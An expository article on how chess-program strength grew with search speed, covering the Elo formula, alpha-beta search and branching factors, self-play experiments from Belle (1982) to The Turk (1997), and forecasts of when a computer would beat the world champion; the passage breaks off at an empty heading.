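# Elo gains per doubling of chess search speed, and what they anticipate about scaling laws

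## How chess strength and search effort are measured

A chess program picks its move by working through the moves it could play, the possible replies, the answers to those replies, and so on until its time runs out. On a faster computer, the same program searches further in the same time and generally plays better. In the late 1970s, computer chess researchers began to measure how much better, often by having copies of one program play each other at different depths or speeds. Over the years they found gains of roughly 50 to 100 rating points for every doubling of speed. They argued for two decades about whether the gains were shrinking, and they used these measurements to forecast when a machine would beat the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, when it won a match against Garry Kasparov.

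The curve is an early relative of what AI researchers now call scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a system's performance to its computation, data or size. It differs from the best-known scaling laws in that the chess researchers varied the computation spent on each move during play (inference compute) and kept the program the same.

"Points per doubling" joins a quantity from the theory of tournament ratings to one from the theory of tree search. Both need some care.

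### The Elo scale

Arpad Elo developed the Elo rating system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. FIDE, the world chess federation, adopted it in 1970. *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (Elo, 1978) describes how the system converts a difference between two ratings into a scoring rate, and vice versa. The scoring rate is points won divided by games played, with a draw counting as half a point. A player who wins 60 games out of 100, draws 30 and loses 10 has a scoring rate of 75%.

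The usual conversion today is a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that starts near zero, passes through one half and levels off near one. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, set out the American federation's version. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the expected scoring rate w is

w = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Solving for D gives the form that experimenters need, since they start from a match result and want a rating difference:

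D = 400 · log10( w / (1 − w) )

For a scoring rate w, the odds are w/(1 − w), so a rate of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.477, and multiplying it by 400 gives an Elo difference of 191 points. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the difference is 241 points.

| Scoring rate | Odds | Difference by the logistic formula | Difference in FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
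| 60% | 1.5 | 70 | 72 |
| 64% | 1.8 | 100 | 102 |
| 75% | 3 | 191 | 193 |
| 80% | 4 | 241 | 240 |
| 90% | 9 | 382 | 366 |
| 95% | 19 | 512 | 470 |
| 99% | 99 | 798 | 677 |

The last column comes from the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), and it differs because FIDE has kept the curve that Elo first chose. Elo assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game along a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 points. The difference between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of 200 times the square root of 2, or about 283 points, and a table of the normal distribution converts between rating differences and expected scores. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, an older page of its handbook, describes the logistic formula as a close approximation to the tables. This is true in the middle of the range, but at 99% the two are 121 points apart,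 so a rating difference calculated from a very lopsided match depends a good deal on which curve the experimenter used.

Experimenters can avoid lopsided scores by matching neighbours (a program searching to depth 5 against its copy at depth 6, then 6 against 7) and adding up the rating differences. This works if odds multiply, an assumption about players that could be false. Suppose A scores 3 to 1 against B, a difference of 191 points, and B scores 3 to 1 against C. The logistic formula then predicts that A will score 9 to 1 against C, which is 90%, or 382 points. Elo outlined a test of this assumption in which four players, each rated 200 points above the next, play long matches against one another. For the pairs 400 points apart, the normal curve predicts that the stronger player will score 92.3% and the logistic curve predicts 90.9%. For the pair 600 points apart, they predict 98.3%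 and 96.9%. Elo knew of no such test among human players. A series of copies of one program, each searching a little deeper than the last, comes fairly close to this design.

The formula converts a score into a rating difference however few games were played, so estimates from short matches are noisy. In a 100-game match without draws that ends at 75%, the standard error of the scoring rate is about 4.3 percentage points, or about 40 rating points. With 20 games it is about 90 rating points. Draws reduce the error somewhat, but detecting a gain of 75 points, or a fall in that gain from 75 to 60, still takes hundreds of games or more.

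People have played too few games against computers to measure precisely how search speed affects strength. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan estimates that all the notable human-computer encounters under standard tournament conditions over 40 years total in the low hundreds of games, with at most a dozen for any major version of a machine. Self-play matches are useful because they need only machine time. In these matches, two copies of one program differ only in search depth, speed or time.

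### Ratings belong to a pool

The formula sets only the differences between ratings, not their absolute level. Elo kept 2000 as the upper level for a strong club player because American players were used to it, and he called the numbers entirely arbitrary. A rating therefore has meaning only within a pool, the set of players who have met each other directly or through common opponents. Benchmarks from one rating list do not apply to another. For the FIDE scale, Regan gives 2200 as the informal threshold for a master, 2500 as the requirement for a grandmaster, and 2851 as Kasparov's peak.

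Ratings from two pools of human players can differ widely, as the US Chess and FIDE lists show. When a player has only a FIDE rating, US Chess converts it to set an initial rating. Glickman and Doan give the rule for FIDE ratings above 2000 as 20 + 1.02 × FIDE, so 2500 becomes 2570. For ratings of 2000 and below, the rule is −1073 + 1.5667 × FIDE, so a 400-point gap on the FIDE list corresponds to about 627 points on the US Chess list. These rules are hard to get right. Glickman (2025), in *Ratings Committee Report*, describes an error in the March 2024 version that had typically made US Chess ratings about 200 points too high for players with FIDE ratings under 2000.

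Ratings within a pool also shift over time, sometimes because a federation adjusts them. In March 2024 FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by two-fifths of its distance from 2000, so a player rated 1500 moved to 1700 (US Chess, 2024). Ratings in the American pool have drifted without any such decision. Glickman's committee found that the average was still falling in 2025 and was well below its level at the end of 1997.

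Ratings on engine lists (an engine is a chess program without its display) are even harder to compare with human ratings. ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* notes that these ratings come only from games between computers. The compilers of the Swedish list, SSDF, tried for years to keep theirs in line with human ratings. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, they lowered the whole list by about 70 points in 1989 and by another 100 in 2000 because the top engines were rated too high relative to humans. The Computer Chess Index (2026), which runs controlled engine matches, treats its own ratings and those of the website Lichess as not directly comparable.

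Lowering every rating on a list by 100 points does not affect the measured gain per doubling, because the differences between ratings stay the same, but stretching or compressing the list does. FIDE's 2024 change shrank every gap below 2000 by 40%, so a gain of 100 points measured in that range before the change would have been 60 points after it.

Differences between rating pools affect forecasts more than estimates of the Elo gain per doubling, because a forecast also depends on the rating itself. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, reported a rating of 2552 for Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue. That was a US federation rating, so comparing it with Kasparov's FIDE rating meant allowing for the gap between the two pools.

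Even within one rating pool, the formula only approximates human results. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, describes an earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments played between 2010 and 2014, in which results did not follow the probabilities in FIDE's table. Regan notes that players with a 200-point advantage score a little under 75%, and attributes the shortfall to uncertainty in the ratings. Two copies of a program form their own pool, free of drift and conversion errors, but a 100-point difference between them may not carry over to games against other opponents.

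### How a program searches

Programmers measure search depth in plies. One ply is one move by one side, so a White move and the Black reply make two. A classical program builds a tree whose root is the current position on the board. All the positions it can reach with one move are one ply down, and all the positions after the opponent's replies are two plies down. Each position the program examines is a node, and programmers measure search speed in nodes per second.

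When a chess program's lookahead stops before the game is over, the winner is still unknown, so the program scores the position with an evaluation function, a formula that does not look further ahead. The largest part of the score is usually material. In Regan's description, a pawn counts 100, a knight or bishop 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen between 850 and 1,000, with corrections for factors such as pawn structure, mobility and king safety. Deep Thought's function had about 120 adjustable parameters.

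The program then works backwards from the scores by a rule known as minimax. On its own turns it takes the move with the highest value. On the opponent's turns it assumes the reply with the lowest. Here is a two-ply search with invented scores, in which the program has three moves and the opponent has three replies to each:

| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Score after third reply | Value of the move |
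|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Move B could lead to a 9, but the opponent will choose the reply that leaves 2. The best score the program can guarantee is 4, with move C. Plain minimax requires all nine scores to determine this.

Alpha-beta search finds the same move while examining fewer scores. After examining all three replies to A, the program has a move that guarantees at least 3. It turns to B, where the first reply leaves only 2. B is therefore worth at most 2, so the program skips the other two replies and goes on to C, examining seven scores in total. If it had started with C, which guarantees 4, it could have rejected A and B after one reply each and examined only five scores. The method is named after alpha and beta, the two bounds that the program carries down the tree to record what each side can already secure.

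The saving from alpha-beta pruning depends on the order in which the program examines moves. The program has to consider every reply to a good move to establish its value, but it can discard a bad move after finding one strong reply. With perfect ordering, it therefore needs to search every move only at every other ply, which reduces the number of end positions to roughly the square root of the full count. Programs approach this ideal by searching to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and using the results of each search to sort the moves for the next.

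The effective branching factor is the factor by which the work grows from one round of search to the next. Hsu and colleagues put the number of moves in a typical position at about 38, so each new ply has about 38 times as many positions as the one before. Alpha-beta reduces this factor to about six, since the square root of 38 is 6.2. Regan gives a range of 30 to 40 moves and also gets about six. A classical program can also store results from earlier in the search and skip positions it has already reached by a different order of moves. With this saving, a factor between 5 and 6 is a fair estimate.

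Searching eight plies with 38 moves per position produces about 4.3 trillion end positions, which would take Deep Thought 67 days at 750,000 positions per second. With a branching factor of six, the same depth produces 1.7 million end positions and takes a little over two seconds. The growth is still exponential, so three more plies raise the time to eight minutes.

Depth figures from different programs are hard to compare. Nearly all programs follow captures beyond the nominal depth until the position is quiet, since stopping halfway through an exchange of pieces gives absurd scores, and many extend forcing lines much further. Later programs also search less promising moves to a reduced depth, which by Regan's account is enough to bring the branching factor below 2. Each extra ply in these programs therefore takes less computation but covers fewer moves thoroughly. Programs also count depth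 differently. The engine Rybka treated its bottom four levels as one unit, so its reported depth of 10 compares best with 13 or 14 in other programs. A doubling of speed means the same thing for every program, so it is the better measure for comparisons across decades.

### From plies to doublings

Many of the early experimenters reported points per ply, and later ones more often reported points per doubling. Converting between them takes one line. If a further ply multiplies the work by b, it costs log2(b) doublings, where log2 is the logarithm to base 2. At a factor of six that is 2.58 doublings, because 2 to the power 2.58 is about 6. Spreading the value of the ply evenly over those doublings gives

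Elo per doubling = Elo per ply ÷ log2(b)

At a branching factor of 5.5, each extra ply takes 2.46 doublings of search effort, so a program that gains 250 Elo points per ply gains 250 ÷ 2.46, or about 102 points per doubling. At 200 points per ply and a factor of 6, the gain is 200 ÷ 2.58, or about 77. Modern researchers often think in tenfold steps. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so its gain is 3.32 times as large.

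| Points per ply | Effective branching factor | Doublings per ply | Points per doubling | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5.5 | 2.46 | 102 | 338 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.32 | 86 | 286 |
| 200 | 6 | 2.58 | 77 | 257 |
| 100 | 6 | 2.58 | 39 | 129 |
| 77 | 2 | 1.00 | 77 | 256 |

A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so if the gain per doubling stayed constant, it would be worth about 1,000 points on the first row and about 770 on the third. The second and third rows also show that a small error in the branching factor has a fairly small effect. Using 5 instead of 6 changes the gain per doubling by nine points.

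Converting doublings of search speed into plies of depth relies on some assumptions. If each extra ply multiplies the number of nodes by six, one doubling adds only 0.39 of a ply. A fixed-depth search cannot go 0.39 of a ply deeper, so the figure is an average for timed games, where the program completes an extra round of search in some positions and not in others. The conversion also assumes that a doubling yields twice as many useful nodes. Doubling the thinking time nearly achieves this, but doubling the number of processors does not, because processors searching in parallel do some work that a single processor would have skipped.

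### Two meanings of diminishing returns

Suppose a program gains exactly 100 points with every doubling, for ever. Its rating R then follows a simple law:

R = R0 + 100 · log2(C / C0)

where C is the computation spent per move and R0 the rating at some starting amount C0. Plotted against the number of doublings, this is a straight line. Plotted against the computation itself, it flattens quickly. The first 100 points cost one extra unit of computation and the tenth 100 cost 512. Anyone who pays for the hardware would call that diminishing returns, and would be right. Steady progress in rating requires exponentially growing effort.

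Chess researchers took for granted that steady rating gains require exponentially more search. They used "diminishing returns" for a different question, whether each further ply or doubling of speed adds fewer Elo points than the one before. If the gain starts at 100 points and drops by 10 with each doubling, ten doublings yield 550 points. A forecaster who assumed a constant gain would predict 1,000 and overestimate the total by 450 points, more than the gap between a master and a grandmaster.

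If each extra ply of search multiplies the work by six and adds about the same amount of strength, then strength must grow with the logarithm of the work. The exponential growth in work follows almost mechanically from the shape of the search tree, but the roughly constant gain per ply is an empirical finding about chess. Nothing in the rules of the game or in the Elo formula requires the ninth ply to add as much strength as the fifth, and there are reasons to expect it to add less, such as the growing share of draws between very strong players. The gain per ply therefore has to be measured in matches.

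The Elo gain per ply can also fall while the gain per doubling stays the same. In the third and last rows of the table above, a program with a branching factor of 6 gains 200 points per ply and one with a branching factor of 2 gains 77, but both gain 77 per doubling. The second program gains less per ply because an extra ply multiplies its search effort by 2 instead of 6. Inferring the value of computer speed from shrinking gains per ply, such as those in Regan's summary of the Belle experiments (about 200 points per ply at first, with diminishing returns beyond depth 7), therefore also requires the branching factor at each depth.

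## Self-play experiments from Belle to The Turk, 1978 to 1997

### The first curves

James Gillogly and Monty Newborn independently published the first comparisons of chess strength with computing power in 1978. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reviewed later experiments and knew of no earlier comparisons.

Gillogly had written the chess program Tech at Carnegie Mellon University. *The technology chess program*, which introduced Tech, describes a deliberately simple design. The program searched every legal move, scored the final positions by material alone, and used a little positional analysis only to choose between moves with equal material scores. Gillogly proposed Tech as a benchmark. It had so little chess knowledge that it would improve mainly because computers improved, so programmers could check whether the extra work in a more elaborate program was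 enough to beat Tech.

In a 1978 doctoral thesis, Gillogly turned the benchmark into a "technology curve", which plots playing strength against machine power. The Chess Programming Wiki defines machine power as the binary logarithm of nodes per second, so each unit on the horizontal axis is one doubling of speed, and the slope is the Elo gain per doubling.

The curve can also help separate the quality of a program from the speed of its computer. Suppose two programs have the same rating, but one examines eight times as many positions per second, which is three doublings. If each doubling is worth 100 points, the slower program makes up about 300 points through better chess knowledge. Alexander Szabo used the curve this way in a 1984 master's thesis at the University of British Columbia, and found that Nuchess was the best program of its time by this measure.

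In *Re: Limitations of brute-force programs* (1981), a message to the newsgroup net.chess, Gillogly reported that Tech played at class D level (1200 to 1399 on the American scale). Raising its time from 120 minutes for 50 moves to 150 minutes added about 80 rating points, and another half hour added about as much again. A quarter more time is about a third of a doubling, so the first increase implies roughly 250 points per doubling. Tech needed 25 times the speed to search two plies deeper, or 5 times per ply, which would make a single ply worth nearly 600 points. No experiment in the next 16 years found a gain close to that. These figures are weak evidence, because they are one person's recollections of a weak program, without match scores. Gillogly expected the gains to level off a few rating classes higher.

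In the same message, Gillogly put the theoretical limit of brute force for Tech at about 13 plies, using some 400,000 processors in parallel. As Gillogly remembered it, the speed of light would have prevented going further. If each extra ply takes 5 times as much computation, 400,000 processors can add at most eight plies. Gillogly had no good estimate of such a machine's rating, but thought it would find tactical ideas deep enough to look like strategy.

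Newborn organised computer chess tournaments and entered them with a program called Ostrich. He compared the ratings that many different programs had earned in play with the number of nodes each searched in three minutes, the average time for a move in a tournament game. He suggested that doubling the speed of a brute-force program adds 100 rating points.

Comparisons between different programs can't isolate the effect of speed, because the programs differ in other ways too. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2006), Newborn credits a software change, iterative deepening (searching to depth 1, then 2, then 3), with lifting programs from a weak class A to almost master level within a year or two. Class A begins at 1800 and master level at 2200, so the change added perhaps 300 points, as much as three doublings of speed under Newborn's rule. If the teams with the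 fastest computers also tended to have the newest software, some of the 100 points per doubling came from the software. To measure the effect of speed alone, an experimenter has to hold the program fixed.

### Thompson's matches with Belle

Ken Thompson ran the first self-play matches with Belle, a chess machine that he and Joe Condon designed and built at Bell Laboratories. Belle was the reigning world computer champion at the time. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, it had special circuits for generating moves and evaluating positions, and by 1980 it could examine 160,000 positions per second. In the matches, two copies of Belle played each other, one searching exactly one ply deeper. Each copy searched every position to its assigned depth however long that took, so the result didn't depend on how fast the hardware was.

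In the first experiment, Thompson played five matches of 20 games between versions searching one ply apart, from depth 3 against depth 4 up to depth 7 against depth 8. The depth-3 version scored 4 points out of 20 against the depth-4 version, which by the logistic formula is a difference of 241 rating points. The depth-4 version scored 5.5 out of 20 against the depth-5 version, a difference of 168. The average over all five matches was 246 points per ply, so the three deeper matches must have averaged about 274. The measured gain did not shrink overall as depth increased, though with only 20 games in each match, the differences between 168, 241 and 274 could easily be chance.

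For the second experiment, Condon and Thompson ran a round robin in which every version from depth 4 to depth 9 played 20 games against every other, for a total of 300 games. The average gain was now 217 points per ply.

Condon and Thompson compared their results with Newborn's rule of 100 points per doubling, which comes to about 250 points per ply at their assumed branching factor of 5.5. They found that the rule held between depths 4 and 6, the range in which Newborn had observed existing programs. At greater depths, they wrote, ratings grew more slowly than predicted. They left any major conclusions to the reader.

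Readers have since placed the bend at slightly different points. Heinz sees a hint of it from depth 6 onwards, and Regan sees it beyond depth 7. Newborn, in his 1997 book *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, puts it at ratings above 2000. He contrasts this with his own curve, in which ratings rise almost linearly with search depth up to about 2500. The two curves need not conflict if Newborn's includes different programs, as his 1978 comparison did. Better software would then have kept his line straight, while Belle used the same evaluation function at every depth.

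The book dates both experiments to the late 1970s, but later authors give 1982 and 1983 because the experiments appeared in print in those years. Newborn supposes that Thompson stopped where he did because deeper searches took too long, and a rough calculation supports this. With about 1.7 million end positions at depth 8 and a factor of 6 for each further ply, a machine examining 160,000 positions per second needs about ten seconds for a depth-8 search, one minute for depth 9 and six minutes for depth 10. In a game of 80 moves, the depth-10 side alone would search for more than eight hours, so a 20-game match would take at least a week.

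In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), an interview with John Mashey, Thompson remembered the curve as a gain of 100 points for every doubling of computing power. He called it asymptotic, meaning that it would eventually level off, but said that Belle had been "in the high rise part of the asymptote", where one can't tell when the levelling will begin. His account is a little more favourable than the 1983 results, which average 88 points per doubling and show smaller gains at the deeper plies than the rule predicted.

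### Later programs, and handicaps in time

Over the next 15 years, several other teams repeated Thompson's experiment with their own programs, and two of them varied time or speed instead of depth. A time handicap gives the gain per doubling directly, so the branching factor isn't needed.

Alexander and Barbara Szabo published the first of these in 1988, using their program TechMate. On two linked Atari ST home computers, they played 6,882 games between versions of TechMate with different thinking times. The average gain was 156 points per doubling of time, the highest figure of the period. The gain fell slightly at longer times, but matches ranged from 32 to 1,367 games, and the versions with long thinking times played too few to show whether the fall was real. The slow hardware may explain part of the high average, since Gillogly's figures for Tech also suggest that gains are largest for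 programs that search very little.

Peter Mysliwietz's 1994 experiment is the cleaner measurement. He ran his program Zugzwang on different numbers of parallel processors to produce a series of versions, each roughly twice as fast as the last. Neighbouring versions played 50 games against each other. Over nine doublings, a 512-fold increase in speed, the program gained 981 points, an average of 109 per doubling, with no sign of a decline. In Arsenault's newsgroup discussion *Suggested chess experiment* (1999), Heinz estimated with 95% confidence that the true gain per doubling was between 76 and 143 points. Even this experiment is therefore too imprecise to distinguish Newborn's 100 points from 80 or 130.

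The experiments with Hitech, Phoenix and The Turk all followed Thompson's design. In 1990, Hans Berliner's team at Carnegie Mellon published the results of a large round robin between their chess machine Hitech and a simplified version of it, Lotech, and they also based a forecast on those results. Both programs played at every depth from 4 to 9 plies. Each extra ply added an average of 195 Elo points for Hitech and 232 for Lotech.

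Jonathan Schaeffer's Phoenix played six 20-game matches against itself in 1996, from depth 3 against depth 4 to depth 8 against depth 9. Each extra ply added an average of 228 Elo points. The last match is only weak evidence that the gains were falling, because it is a single match.

The Turk, a program by Yngvi Björnsson and Andreas Junghanns, played 80-game matches over the same depths in 1997. It gained an average of about 200 Elo points per ply, and from depth 6 onwards the deeper version scored a higher percentage with each added ply. Condon and Thompson had seen the opposite with Belle over those depths. The Turk's matches had four times as many games as Belle's, so its result deserves somewhat more weight, but not enough to rule out a gentle decline.

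| Published | Program | What differed between the copies | Games per match | Games in total | Points per ply | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | Depth, 3 to 8 plies | 20 | 100 | 246 | 100 |
| 1983 | Belle | Depth, 4 to 9 plies | 20 | 300 | 217 | 88 |
| 1988 | TechMate | Thinking time | 32 to 1,367 | 6,882 | – | 156 |
| 1990 | Hitech | Depth, 4 to 9 plies | 16 | 1,056 (with Lotech) | 195 | 75 to 84 |
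| 1990 | Lotech | Depth, 4 to 9 plies | 16 | (same games) | 232 | 90 to 100 |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | Speed, nine doublings | 50 | 450 | – | 109 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | Depth, 3 to 9 plies | 20 | 120 | 228 | 88 to 98 |
| 1997 | The Turk | Depth, 3 to 9 plies | 80 | 480 | about 200 | 77 to 86 |

In the last column, the figures for TechMate and Zugzwang are direct measurements of the gain per doubling, and the rest are conversions. The figures for Belle use the branching factor of 5.5 that Condon and Thompson assumed. The branching factor is uncertain for the other four programs, so their ranges show the gain for factors between 5 and 6.

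Apart from TechMate's, all the results fall between 75 and 109 points per doubling. That is fairly close agreement for programs by different authors on very different hardware, and the range includes the 100 points that Newborn had taken from tournament results. The agreement also holds over a wide range of search effort, since the five plies of the second Belle experiment multiply the work about 5,000 times, or a little over 12 doublings.

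The conversions are less reliable than they seem because "fixed depth" can mean two things. Strictly, it means that a program searches every line to exactly the same length. But Heinz points out that most programmers mean only that the program stops after a certain round of iterative deepening, while still using its usual extensions and reductions. An extra nominal ply may then multiply the search effort by more or less than 5 or 6. Heinz found that published descriptions often did not specify the exact meaning.

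The experiments gave conflicting results on whether the gain was falling. The second Belle series, TechMate and the Hitech ratings showed signs of a decline, Zugzwang showed none, and in The Turk's matches the gain grew. None of them had enough games to settle the question. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) summarized the chess results as a score of roughly 80% for a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent, an otherwise identical copy. That figure is slightly high, since 80% corresponds to 241 Elo points and most of the averages are lower. They argued that the returns do diminish, but that programs' frequent errors at these depths hide the effect. In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, published the same year, Junghanns and Schaeffer called the apparently linear chess results misleading.

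### Hitech against Lotech

Berliner's experiment was the only one in the series to use two different programs. Hitech and Lotech shared a search but had different evaluation functions. Lotech's covered material, how close pieces were to the centre, and pawn structure. Hitech's added king safety and other specific knowledge. By playing every version of each program against every version of the other, the team could measure how much this extra knowledge was worth and how many plies of search would make up for its absence.

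Many programmers of the time expected search to win this comparison. In his oral history, Newborn argued that a faster computer eventually catches up with a smarter, slower one. He was thinking mainly of rules that narrow the search by discarding unpromising moves, which he said work most of the time but also discard the surprising moves that win games. As early evidence, he cited a match of 1966 and 1967 in which a Soviet program that relied more on brute force dominated a selective American one. Lotech's handicap was different, because it looked at the same moves as Hitech but evaluated the resulting positions with less knowledge.

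Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Crafty, copied out the complete results in the discussion that Arsenault started. He mistyped a few scores, but each can be recovered from its row total and the opponent's entry. The next table gives the points Lotech scored against Hitech in each 16-game match, by how much deeper Lotech searched.

| Hitech's depth | Lotech at the same depth | Lotech 1 ply deeper | Lotech 2 plies deeper | Lotech 3 plies deeper |
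|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 8.5 | – |
| 8 | 2.5 | 2 | – | – |
| 9 | 2.5 | – | – | – |

At equal depth, Hitech won 76 of the 96 points, or 79%, which corresponds to a rating difference of about 230 points. Its extra knowledge was therefore worth roughly as many rating points as one ply of search. In the shallowest matches, an extra ply did make up for Lotech's lack of that knowledge, as Lotech at depth 5 drew 8–8 with Hitech at depth 4.

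Further down the table, one extra ply was no longer enough for Lotech to break even, and its score with that advantage fell from 8 points out of 16 to 6.5, 5.5, 5 and finally 2. Against Hitech at depths 6 and 7, it needed about two extra plies to break even. Hyatt took the results to show that Lotech at depth 9 was level with Hitech at depth 6, a gap of three plies, but Lotech won that match 9.5–6.5. Lotech's closest match at depth 9 was its 8.5–7.5 win over Hitech at depth 7.

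In these matches, knowledge mattered more as both programs searched deeper. If knowledge and search were simply substitutes, it should have mattered less, since a deep search can find the danger to an exposed king without built-in knowledge of it. With 16 games per pairing, the trend could be weaker than it looks, but there is no sign of the opposite. Searching two plies deeper takes 25 to 36 times the computation, or about five doublings. A programmer who could add Hitech's knowledge while slowing the program down by less than that would have had a stronger program at these depths. The fixed-depth comparison leaves out the slowdown, because each version took whatever time it needed.

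Newborn's claim holds in a limited form. With enough extra depth, Lotech did overtake Hitech, and at depth 9 it beat every version of Hitech up to depth 7. But the speed Lotech needed to overtake Hitech went up as Hitech searched deeper.

The round robin also tests the assumption that odds multiply, for which Elo knew of no suitable matches between human players. The assumption holds up well among the versions of Hitech. Based on the matches between versions one ply apart, the formula predicts that a version searching two plies deeper will score 93% on average. The deeper version scored 59 points out of 64, or 92%, in the four such matches. For Lotech, the prediction is 97% and the result was 95%.

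The assumption that odds multiply fails badly between the two programs. Lotech at depth 9 beat Lotech at depth 8 by 14–2, and depth 8 beat depth 7 by the same score, which implies odds of 49 to 1 for two plies. Lotech at depth 7 had scored 5.5 out of 16 against Hitech at depth 6. Multiplying the odds predicts that Lotech at depth 9 would score 15.4 points against the same opponent, but it scored 9.5. Against Hitech at depth 7, the predicted score was 14.7 and the actual score was 8.5.

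Each of those two plies was worth 338 rating points when Lotech played itself, but 89 against Hitech at depth 6 and 138 against Hitech at depth 7. For the same reason, the published averages of 195 and 232 points per ply are lower than the 237 for Hitech and 305 for Lotech calculated from matches between neighbouring depths alone. The published averages presumably come from ratings fitted to the whole tournament, including the games between the two programs.

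A likely explanation is that two copies of one program miss the same things. The deeper copy finds nearly everything the shallower one finds, and a little more, so even a small advantage in depth decides many games. Hitech could beat Lotech in ways that Lotech's evaluation function missed at any of these depths, such as by attacking a badly protected king, and an extra ply helped less in games between the two. Heinz cites the Hitech paper on the unresolved question of how large self-play rating differences really are.

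The agreement between Newborn's rule and the Belle matches is therefore weaker support for 100 points per doubling than it appears, because Newborn's figure probably includes some progress in software and Thompson's probably includes some of this exaggeration from self-play. Both errors raise the estimate. Humans differ from a chess program far more than Hitech differs from Lotech, so the slope against human opponents could well have been lower than either figure.

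## Forecasts of when a machine would beat the world champion, 1978 to 1996

To predict a date from the self-play measurements, a forecaster needed to know how far the best machine was behind the world champion and how quickly chess computers would get faster. The forecaster also had to assume that points gained against other programs would carry over to games against humans. Some researchers did this calculation. Others plotted the ratings of past programs by year and extended the line, and many simply gave an opinion. After Deep Blue's victory, Levy (1997) compared the educated guesses with two extrapolations, one based on nodes per second and the other on the yearly gain in strength.

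### Levy's bets

David Levy, a Scottish champion and International Master (the title below grandmaster), made his first forecast as a bet. In 1968 he beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a casual game at a party. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. As Levy recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he offered to bet £500, more than half his yearly salary, that none would. Three other researchers joined McCarthy's side, and the stakes rose to £1,250.

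Levy won in August 1978, beating the program Chess 4.7 by 3½ points to 1½. He had prepared to check for short tactical tricks and otherwise follow plans too long for the program to search. With the match nearly won, he tried sharp tactical play in the fourth game and lost. In 1984 he returned to his earlier method, beat Cray Blitz 4–0 and collected on a second bet.

Levy had changed his mind about the machines by then. In about 1973 he had written that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. In a 1979 interview he was certain that one would come, but he gave no year. Both remarks appear in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a machine would ever beat the best human.

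### Thompson's 12 or 13 plies

Thompson based a forecast on the Belle measurements, but stated it in plies rather than years. In his 2005 oral history, he recalled working out in the early 1980s, with calculations he called "really fake-y", that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would be world class. Such a machine might not win the title, but it would be comparable to the players who competed for it. Belle was searching eight plies at the time, and he put its strength at about 2300.

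Thompson's forecasts were more cautious than his own rule of 100 points per doubling of search speed. The highest rating any human had reached at the time was Bobby Fischer's 2785, or roughly 2900 on the American scale used for Belle, which put Fischer about 600 points ahead of the machine. At 250 points per ply, Belle would have closed that gap with two or three more plies. Thompson allowed four or five, which works out at 120 to 150 points per ply, or about 50 to 60 per doubling. He had apparently made some allowance for the smaller gains in his second experiment.

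With a branching factor of 5.5, searching four or five plies deeper requires 900 to 5,000 times Belle's speed, or roughly 150 million to 800 million positions per second. That is 10 to 12 doublings, which would take 10 to 12 years if hardware speed doubled every year, or 20 to 25 years if it doubled every two years.

Thompson's account dates from more than 20 years after the event, and little from the time survives to check it against. Gillogly mentioned "Ken Thompson's 11 ply" in the 1981 newsgroup message, as a figure similar to the 13-ply limit for Tech, and ended by asking where Thompson had recorded his rating equations. The message is too brief to show whether 11 plies was the most that Thompson thought a machine like Belle could ever reach. If it was, world-class play was slightly out of range.

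### A straight line through the years

Levy (1986), in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, plotted by year the performance ratings of programs in events against humans, fitted a straight line and extended it to the level of the world champion. A performance rating is the rating that matches a player's results in a single event. Levy's method did not use plies or nodes.

Two accounts give different years for when the line reached championship level. In *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a newsgroup discussion, Jay Whitley summarised the forecast from a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn. In his summary, the data ran from 1967 to 1985 and the line reached championship level in 1994. Levy, interviewed in 2005, remembered the year as 1997 and called his prediction "spot on". Whitley's account deserves more trust because he wrote it four years before anyone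 knew the answer. Levy may have been thinking of a different version of the graph.

A small change in slope accounts for the difference between the two dates. Hsu and colleagues give two points that are enough to draw a crude version of the line. The program MacHack reached the level of an average tournament player, about 1500, in 1966, and Belle passed 2200 in 1983. That is a gain of 700 points in 17 years, or 41 per year. At that rate, the line rises from 2200 to 2800 by about 1998. Reaching 2800 in 1994 would take 55 points per year.

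Unlike the speed curve, Levy's method accounts for better software. A forecast based on self-play experiments leaves out whatever programmers will learn in the meantime, and Levy thought this learning was the main cause of the steady yearly improvement. At every tournament, programmers talked between rounds and went home with each other's ideas. The weakness of extrapolating ratings by date is that it ignores the causes of improvement, so it could not predict what would happen if a company built a machine a thousand times faster than the last.

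### The Edmonton survey

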